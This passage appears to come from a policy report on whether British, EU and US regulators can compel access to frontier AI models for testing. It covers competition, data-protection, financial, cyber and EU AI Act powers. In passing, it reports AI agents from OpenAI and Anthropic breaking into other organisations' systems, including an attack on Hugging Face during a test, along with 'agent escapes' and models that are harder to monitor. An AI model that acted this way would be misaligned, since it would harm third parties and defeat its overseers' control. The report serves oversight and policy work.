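The CMA can use section 69 against anyone with information relevant to its work on digital markets. Most of that work concerns companies with "strategic market status". Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can give a company this status only after an investigation, and only for a digital activity linked to the United Kingdom. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, a position of strategic significance and a large turnover. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google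 this status in general search. The decision covered Google's AI summaries but not its Gemini assistant.

The CMA can send a notice to a developer without this status, because it may ask for information while it decides whether to use its other powers. The test would still have to relate to competition. The CMA might make a developer show whether its assistant recommends the developer's own shopping service over a rival's, but it would struggle to justify testing whether the same model can design a toxin.

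The CMA can impose a fixed penalty of up to 1% of worldwide turnover on a company that fails to comply, and a daily penalty of up to 5% of daily turnover. A developer with a turnover of £20 billion a year would face up to £200 million, plus about £2.7 million for each day it did not comply. These penalties probably give a company a stronger reason to run the test than the threat of AISI suing for damages under a contract would.

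### Data protection law applies during training

The Information Commissioner's Office became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). The Commission enforces the Data Protection Act 2018, which gives it two main ways to investigate an AI developer.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can use an information notice to require an organisation that handles personal data to provide whatever information the ICO reasonably needs for its work. In some investigations it can also demand information from other people. An assessment notice allows it to enter premises, examine documents and equipment, interview staff and observe the organisation processing personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to require an expert's report. Observing how a company uses personal data is close to watching a live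 test, but the law does not clearly allow officials to set the model tasks of their own.

The Information Commission has an advantage over the other regulators because data protection law applies as soon as a developer collects personal data for training. It could send Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, a notice asking where the personal data for an unannounced model came from and whether the model might repeat someone's medical history. It could not use the same notice to find out how well the model hacks computers, unless the answer was relevant to protecting personal data.

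The maximum penalty for ignoring either notice is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Financial regulators can reach some suppliers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, take most of their powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 165 lets them demand documents and information from the firms they authorise. Section 166 lets them require a report from an expert, known as a "skilled person", who can examine working systems as well as paperwork. A company that supplies relevant services to the firm must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can order it to do so.

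Section 165A lets the PRA demand documents directly from a company that provides services to an authorised firm, if the PRA considers the documents relevant to the stability of the financial system. This is useful when the supplier itself has the information.

The regulators can fine authorised firms, and the Act sets no upper limit. If anyone else ignores a formal demand without a reasonable excuse, the High Court can deal with them as if they were in contempt of court.

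Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The regulators can collect information from them directly and make rules for their critical services. If a company breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly or restrict what it sells to financial firms.

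The Treasury designated its first companies, from the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, in July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported a second group on 17 November, which brought the total to nine. *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (The Paypers) lists the other three new companies as Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

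### A bank, its model and its regulator

A British bank might use an American developer's frontier model to answer customers' questions and flag suspicious payments. If the PRA feared that criminals could trick the model into clearing fraudulent payments, it might want to test the model directly, ideally without its safeguards.

The PRA would start with the bank. It could demand the bank's contract with the developer, risk assessment, test results and records of how staff and customers use the model. Using a developer's model would not relieve the bank of its own duties. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* explains that regulated firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures.

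The PRA could then appoint a skilled person to test the system. The skilled person could attack it through the bank's account, using invented customers and payments. This would show how the model behaves with the bank's instructions, data and filters, which matters most for fraud. The bank could not provide a version of the model without the developer's safeguards, because it does not have one.

The expert could ask the developer for help, such as explaining a strange result or sharing its own tests on fraud, and these requests would probably be reasonable. The developer could argue that it does not have to supply a version without safeguards, since the bank never uses one. The expert might reply that criminals could get past the safeguards, so the PRA needs to know what would happen if they did. No court appears to have decided what "reasonable help" covers for an AI model.

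Regulators may also be able to get access through the bank's contract with the developer. British regulators expect contracts for important outsourced services to give the bank, its auditors and the regulator rights of access and audit. If the developer refused to honour those rights, the PRA could restrict or end the bank's use of the model. The developer might grant access to avoid losing a customer, but one bank is a small customer for the largest AI companies.

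If the Treasury designated the developer, the regulators would no longer depend on the bank. They could demand information from the developer, commission an expert report on it and require resilience tests. They could also ask how it planned to introduce a new version of the model, because a bad update might cause the same error at dozens of banks at once. That risk is probably the best argument for giving a financial regulator access to the model before release.

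| What the PRA wants | From the bank | From the developer now | From the developer after designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, test results and records of use | Yes | Yes, if relevant to financial stability | Yes, for the designated services |
| A test of the bank's system | Yes, through a skilled person | Reasonable help for the expert | Help for the expert and its own resilience tests |
| A test without the developer's safeguards | No, because the bank has no such version | Doubtful | Possible, if it bears on the resilience of the service |
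| A new version before release | Only if the bank has early access | No clear power to test it | Plans and evidence about changes to the service, and perhaps a test |

Designation gives regulators oversight of only those company services that are systemic to the financial sector, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The regulators could examine the model that banks rely on for payments, but they would have no obvious reason to test whether it could help someone grow a virus.

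The Treasury would also have to choose the right company within the developer's group. In July it chose Microsoft's Irish operating company, the regional cloud subsidiaries of Google and Amazon, and Oracle's British company, as reported in CNA's *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others*. An AI developer's European sales company might not control the model or employ anyone who could explain it.

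Cloud companies also sell access to frontier models, so a bank may get its model from one of the designated suppliers. The regulators' power to ask about the model would depend on which of the supplier's services they oversee. Even if they could ask, the supplier might know little about how another company trained the model.

### Mythos and the Bank of England

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried the UK's financial authorities, to a small group of organisations. Most British banks could not use it. The Bank of England planned to discuss the model with financial firms at two meetings over the following fortnight, according to Insider, a Greek news site. The Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre were due to attend. Wall Street banks, encouraged by the Trump administration, had already begun testing the model on their own systems.

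At the end of May, British banks still did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis but that access had been "somewhat caught up" in a process with the US administration, according to CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

By mid-July a few banks in Britain had access to Anthropic's Mythos, mostly the local operations of American lenders, according to Harriet Rees, a Treasury-appointed AI adviser on financial services (Cyprus Mail, *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). The head of one of Britain's largest banks said that the big British lenders had no date for getting it. Anthropic said it had begun to supply Mythos 5, the version it launched in June, to organisations outside the United States.

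There is no public sign that the Bank of England, the PRA or the FCA ran Mythos themselves, or that they used a formal notice to get information about it. They probably learned about the model from AISI's tests, the National Cyber Security Centre and talks with banks.

Compulsory powers would not have solved the main problem, because Anthropic was willing to help and the obstacle was in Washington. But the regulators might have learned more from the American lenders. JPMorgan was among the first organisations to receive Mythos, and it has regulated businesses in Britain. The PRA could have asked those businesses what the model had found in their systems and in software that other banks also used, and it may have done so privately. The answers would have helped British banks defend themselves even though they could not use the model.

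Cyprus Mail also reports that Rohit Dhawan, the Treasury's other AI adviser and head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested designating AI companies that banks already depend on as critical suppliers. This would give regulators better information about those companies, but it would neither oblige Anthropic to supply a new model to a British bank nor lift an American restriction.

The regulators have since focused on the banks' defences. In November they began consulting on cyber guidance for financial firms, with examples of good practice that cover attackers who use AI. The number of cyber incidents reported to the FCA in October was the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

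### Takeovers, products and cyber-attacks

Ministers also have powers over company takeovers and product safety, and Parliament was still considering a cyber security bill at the end of November. All three could affect AI developers, but none gives AISI a general right to test their models.

The **National Security and Investment Act 2021** lets ministers examine, block or attach conditions to a deal that gives someone control of a company or valuable asset and creates a risk to national security. They can demand documents and call witnesses. If a foreign company wanted to buy a British AI developer, ministers could perhaps approve the deal on condition that AISI tested its future models. Breaking an order under the Act can bring a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

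The Act defines "asset" broadly, and the term can include software and trade secrets, so a transfer of model weights might count too. But the risk has to come from somebody gaining control, which doesn't happen when OpenAI trains a model and uses it on its own computers.

The **Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025** mainly gives ministers the power to make regulations. These can set safety rules for physical products, including software built into them, and provide for testing and inspection. This could be useful for a talking toy or a household robot, but the Act is a poor fit for a model that people use over the internet, because Parliament wrote it for tangible products.

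The **Cyber Security and Resilience Bill** would update the rules for essential services such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. The bill would also cover large data centres and many companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could designate a supplier as critical if an incident there was likely to significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. An AI developer might qualify, for example, if several hospitals depended on its agents.

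Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says the bill had reached report stage in the House of Lords, where peers debate detailed changes. On 12 October the government said it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks and at ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says further regulations and consultation with industry would follow.

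The amended bill went back to the Commons, where MPs debated it in late November. Miller reports in *Cyber security* that the new clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, who works for a security company, objects that reporting a near miss would be voluntary. The bill had apparently not become law by early December.

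If an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had affected Britain, the new clause might have given ministers a firmer right to information afterwards, but it could not have required a test beforehand. The penalties are also uncertain. Felix's *Building a resilient nation* gives a maximum of £17 million or 4% of global turnover for breaches of the bill, but Felix wrote it in January, long before peers added the clause on AI agents.

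### Could AISI test for a regulator?

Ofcom and the financial regulators have fewer specialists in frontier models than AISI. They could probably lawfully combine their powers with AISI's expertise, but no regulator appears to have tried this in a compulsory test of a frontier model.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* most clearly allows a regulator to bring in specialists from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ofcom can give any person written authorisation to watch a live test, name the person to whom a company must send information, and appoint anyone who appears to have the right skills to write a skilled person's report. An AISI specialist could fill all three roles. The financial regulators have similar freedom to choose a skilled person. Because AISI is part of a government department, a regulator would have to appoint named members of its staff or make an arrangement with the department.

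AISI would have to keep to the regulator's purpose. If Ofcom asked it to test a chatbot for self-harm advice, AISI could not add questions about nerve agents. If it did, a court could find that Ofcom had used its powers improperly, and the developer would have good reason to challenge the next notice.

The law also restricts what regulators can do with confidential information, and in some cases disclosing it without permission is a crime. Regulators can generally share it for their own work, so they could give AISI what it needed for a test. It is much less clear that AISI could keep the results for its own research or use them to brief ministers on national security. A regulator would need legal advice on its own statute, because the exceptions differ between statutes.

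AISI's promises to a developer partly determine what it may share with a regulator, and sharing more could make the developer's engineers less candid. AISI could use separate teams for its voluntary work and its work for regulators, or agree with each developer in advance that it will report only serious dangers.

### The powers compared

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it reach a live test? | Maximum penalty |
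|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's online safety powers | Online service providers and, for information, others who hold it | Ofcom's online safety work | Yes, the company runs it and Ofcom can watch | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, with criminal offences for providers |
| CMA's digital markets powers | Anyone with relevant information | The CMA's digital markets work | Yes, the company runs it | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day |
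| Information Commission's notices | Mainly organisations that handle personal data | Data protection work, including checks on compliance | Officials can observe data processing | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| FCA's and PRA's ordinary powers | Authorised firms and, in part, their suppliers | Financial supervision | Yes, through a skilled person | No fixed limit for firms, contempt proceedings for others |
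| Critical third parties regime | Nine designated suppliers | Oversight of their systemic services | Resilience tests | Public censure and limits on services |
| National Security and Investment Act | Parties to a deal | A change of control that threatens national security | Only if ministers make it a condition of the deal | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover for breaking an order |
| Product Regulation and Metrology Act | Makers and sellers of physical products | Regulations made under the Act | Possibly, under future regulations | Depends on the regulations |
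| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, IT providers and critical suppliers | Cyber security duties and incidents | No general power to test models | Reportedly £17 million or 4% of global turnover |

If a company trains a powerful general-purpose model and only its own engineers use it, no regulator could clearly require a test of whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent. This assumes that the model is not part of a search engine, a bank's systems or a physical product, and that nobody is trying to buy the company. The Information Commission could ask about personal data in the training set if UK data protection law applied, and the CMA might ask about the company's plans if they mattered to competition.

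A British regulator could deliver a notice to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, more easily than to a company in San Francisco, but it would still need a purpose that Parliament had given it.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm, when existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers might be able to use the Act to order an urgent test of a model that was already causing alarm. They could not sensibly use it for routine testing, because they would need evidence of an emergency before they could order the test that might reveal one.

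## How do the European Union and US states require access?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information, but there was no public sign that it had made any developer open a model for testing. American states rely on developers' own documents and, in Illinois, on outside auditors. Several proposals for compulsory federal testing would go further, but Congress has not adopted any.

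### The models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

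The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. AISI has no comparable right to learn that a model exists.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Before its powers began, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than twice that number of technical specialists. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and that its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate of Oxford University.

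### From a request for documents to a test

*Article 91* of the Act covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers tests of a model, and *Article 93* covers action against it.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information.

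Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself to check compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk that affects the EU. The scientific panel can prompt a systemic risk investigation with a formal alert, but the AI Office does not have to wait for one. It can also test for systemic risk without first receiving an inadequate reply to an information request, which could save months if a developer answers slowly.

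In either case the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board is not due to meet again until early March 2027, though the AI Office could presumably consult it in writing.

Article 92 allows access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, fills in much of the detail. The Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test.

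Two other provisions address problems that have arisen in voluntary testing. The Commission can specify the speed and capacity it needs, so a developer could not satisfy the order with an account that allows only five runs at a time. It can also make the developer switch off logging where necessary to keep the test confidential. The regulation does not expressly mention versions without safeguards or set a minimum testing period. The Commission should require both in its decision, because a developer might otherwise argue that its ordinary filters are part of the model.

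Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, but a recall must still be necessary and appropriate, and would be hard to defend in court without test results. The Commission can also discuss the problem with the developer first and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

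In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be both initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer might challenge such an order, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures and the regulation was supposed to settle procedure.

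### Independent experts and secrecy

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It may choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list or hold a competition. When judging experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best-qualified candidates. For example, the organisations working inside OpenAI know its systems unusually well, but their agreements with the company would count against them.

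Developers can object to an expert if they give reasons. The experts must have adequate security and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. *Recital 167*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the general duty of confidentiality to everyone who helps apply the law. This duty covers trade secrets, intellectual property and national security. The AI Office and its experts should also request only data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it.

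If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer can see the evidence against it, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more of the file than the company can. This is fair to the developer, but it makes secret test questions harder to protect. The Commission can withhold some documents in exceptional cases. A British regulator that used classified questions about weapons would need a similar, and probably stronger, exception.

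### The fine

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for developers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

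The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. It can then challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

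For a large developer, a fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company might pay that to protect a very valuable secret. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but doesn't set a daily rate, so the cost of holding out for another month is unclear. The threat of losing the EU market is probably a stronger incentive to comply.

### What the Code of Practice promises

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk and treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life, from development onwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

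Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access signatories should provide, which can include the model's activations, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. These terms are more specific than any in Britain's published memoranda with developers.

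A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it made reasonable efforts and could not find a suitable evaluator. Developers could use the second exception as an excuse while few organisations can do the work. In June the AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

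Under the code, the developer chooses which evaluator gets access to the model. The developer also sends the Commission a report on each model, which should include any reports by outside evaluators. The Commission can request more information under Article 91, but it has to use Article 92 to run the model itself.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, describes the use of outside experts as a legal duty for very capable models. But the Act requires only evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and its recitals mention internal or independent external testing. A developer that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that its own staff may do all the evaluation and testing.

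### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

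Article 91 of the EU AI Act obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to supply the information the AI Office seeks in a "simple request", even though a company can lawfully ignore such a request about some other AI products. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies and described the requests as a preliminary step before any investigation. One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. Another set covered copyright and training data.

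The Commission took a tougher tone after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

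On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned about some cases from the press. She also says the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

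Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court rejected that argument, a developer could largely avoid the EU's powers by keeping its most dangerous model inside the company, much as it could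 avoid those of British regulators.

Supporters of the Act also doubt that the Commission can check what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the Commission to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market.

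### What American states receive

The state laws differ most in whether officials could get the model, an outside auditor's report, or only documents the developer writes about itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, before they release a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the largest companies.

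California has one rule that would help AISI. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials can therefore learn about dangers that no customer has encountered, but they have to rely on the developer's description.

California has also legislated on AI auditors. Rules for auditors can make their reports more reliable, but they do not by themselves give the auditor or the state a right to test a model.

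New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on documents. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, goes further. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety plan, which officials cannot do just by reading the plan. But an audit of a company's procedures may not include testing its model, and a short summary of the findings would give officials little to question.

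These laws would give Britain better information if it copied them, but they would not replace AISI's tests.

### Proposals for compulsory federal testing

The US government's current arrangements, including the White House Accord, are voluntary. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deployment and hand over their code, training data and weights if the department asked. A company that did not comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

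On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for compulsory tests by government bodies or licensed third parties. According to Infocom, his proposal also covers models that companies train or use internally. He wants evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help improve future ones. Under his proposal, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept pace.

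The waiting period would give testers time with a model before any public launch, when outsiders currently see least. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that do not, which helps explain the short wait. Amodei similarly argued that voluntary pledges can leave the public at risk if even one company withdraws. He would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies that followed the rules could still face lawsuits for harm.

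Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic can afford compulsory tests, while a smaller rival may not be able to. Licensed testers would also need protection from commercial pressure if developers could choose and pay them.

To address that problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. It argues for private auditors on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the fee would be optional, so the developers that most need an audit might stay out.

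| Law or proposal | Who would examine the model | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The model, on demand |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer's documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer's documents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An outside auditor | An auditor's findings |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Department of Energy | The model, including its weights on request |
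| Amodei's proposal | Government bodies or licensed third parties | The model or a licensed tester's results |
| Federal clearinghouse | An auditor that the clearinghouse assigns | Probably an auditor's report |

President Trump argues that strict rules could help China to catch up. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so Congress may be more receptive to these proposals in 2027. But Trump could veto a bill, and compulsory American tests would not give AISI access to models unless the law also covered access for allies.

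### What Britain could borrow

The EU's most useful idea for Britain is to make providing access to a model a duty in itself, with a penalty for refusal. The technical details in the implementing regulation are also worth copying, especially the power to set the connection's capacity and switch off the developer's logging. The access a company's own employees have is a useful benchmark, because the company cannot easily claim that providing it is technically impossible.

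Britain should be more cautious about adopting the EU's conditions. If a regulator must show that a developer's documents are insufficient before testing a model, the model may launch while lawyers are still arguing about them. A broad research exemption would exclude the internal models that caused the worst incidents of 2026. California's reports on internal use would be an inexpensive way to find out which of those models to test.

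Britain could also try to learn from the EU's tests. The Commission could publish its general findings or discuss methods with AISI through NAAIMES without disclosing company secrets. Sharing confidential results would be harder. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries only when necessary, and only if the two sides have an arrangement that adequately protects it. The exchange must also comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

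AISI might not qualify, because the provision refers to regulatory authorities and AISI is a research organisation. The Commission could perhaps send the results to a British regulator instead, but that regulator would need a lawful reason to receive them and permission to pass them on. A new agreement between Britain and the EU could name AISI and set rules for storing the results and passing them on. But the agreement could not by itself change the meaning of "regulatory authorities" in the Act, so ministers might first have to give AISI a formal regulatory role.

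The developer could also consent to the exchange. This would be the quickest route when a company already works with both bodies, and would spare its engineers from repeating some tests. Consent would be least reliable when the Commission had found something the company did not want Britain to know. The experts who ran the test could not tell AISI themselves, even if they worked at a British university, because their duty of confidentiality would still apply.

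## What would a British law on model access have to settle?

Ministers have promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models since 2024, but by early December 2026 they had not published a bill. MPs, peers and researchers have made their own proposals, most of which would give somebody a legal right to examine models or keep dangerous ones off the market. The proposals differ on who should hold these powers and what AISI should become. The best arrangement is probably for AISI to test models and a separate regulator to hold the legal powers, with only the most dangerous releases having to wait for a decision.

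### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July said the government would look for suitable legislation, but did not name a bill. By September officials were reportedly drafting one, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The bill would make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

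In 2025 ministers delayed the bill, according to press reports, to see what the Trump administration would do first. That December a minister told MPs that the government wanted AI laws to balance growth and safety (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also promoted an "AI growth lab", where companies could test products under modified rules.

In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer took up Lord Holmes's suggestion of a cross-sector AI bill and proposed that a committee of both Houses take evidence on it first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In August, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he also called Britain the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western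 companies. This was his best evidence that voluntary access worked, but the White House undermined it within weeks.

On 12 October, with access restored, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, replied that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, but 10 Downing Street did not promise a frontier AI bill. The government does not appear to have opened a consultation on such a bill.

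The Commons business and trade committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Even if ministers agreed, developers might not face new duties for some time, since the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has apparently not passed after more than a year.

### What MPs, peers and researchers have proposed

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to close the gap between finding a danger and acting on it. Its report of 13 July called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies a harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The business and trade committee would also let a regulator pause high-risk training and suspend services whose risks a developer cannot control (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons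 Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and access to redress. The committee objects, for example, to systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It wants a dedicated AI Act and a statutory body covering every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, explain that this body could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

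That would be a much larger job than testing frontier models. A fairly simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, and there are many such programs. Testers would compare its results for different groups of applicants, which takes different skills from finding out whether a model can help make a weapon. A single law could cover both kinds of testing, but AISI could not do both with its present staff.

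In September, the human rights committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, presented a more drastic bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade the government, police, armed forces or intelligence services.

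An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also make the main suppliers of AI computing record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, what for. This would help officials spot large training runs in Britain, but most frontier models are trained in the United States. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. The bill is unlikely to go much further because the government does not support it, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

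Peers tried to use the cyber bill instead. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government opposed the single regulator. Amending this bill could have given AISI powers sooner than waiting for a new one, but reports of the version that returned to the Commons in November mention no power for AISI to test models.

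### Which developers should the law cover?

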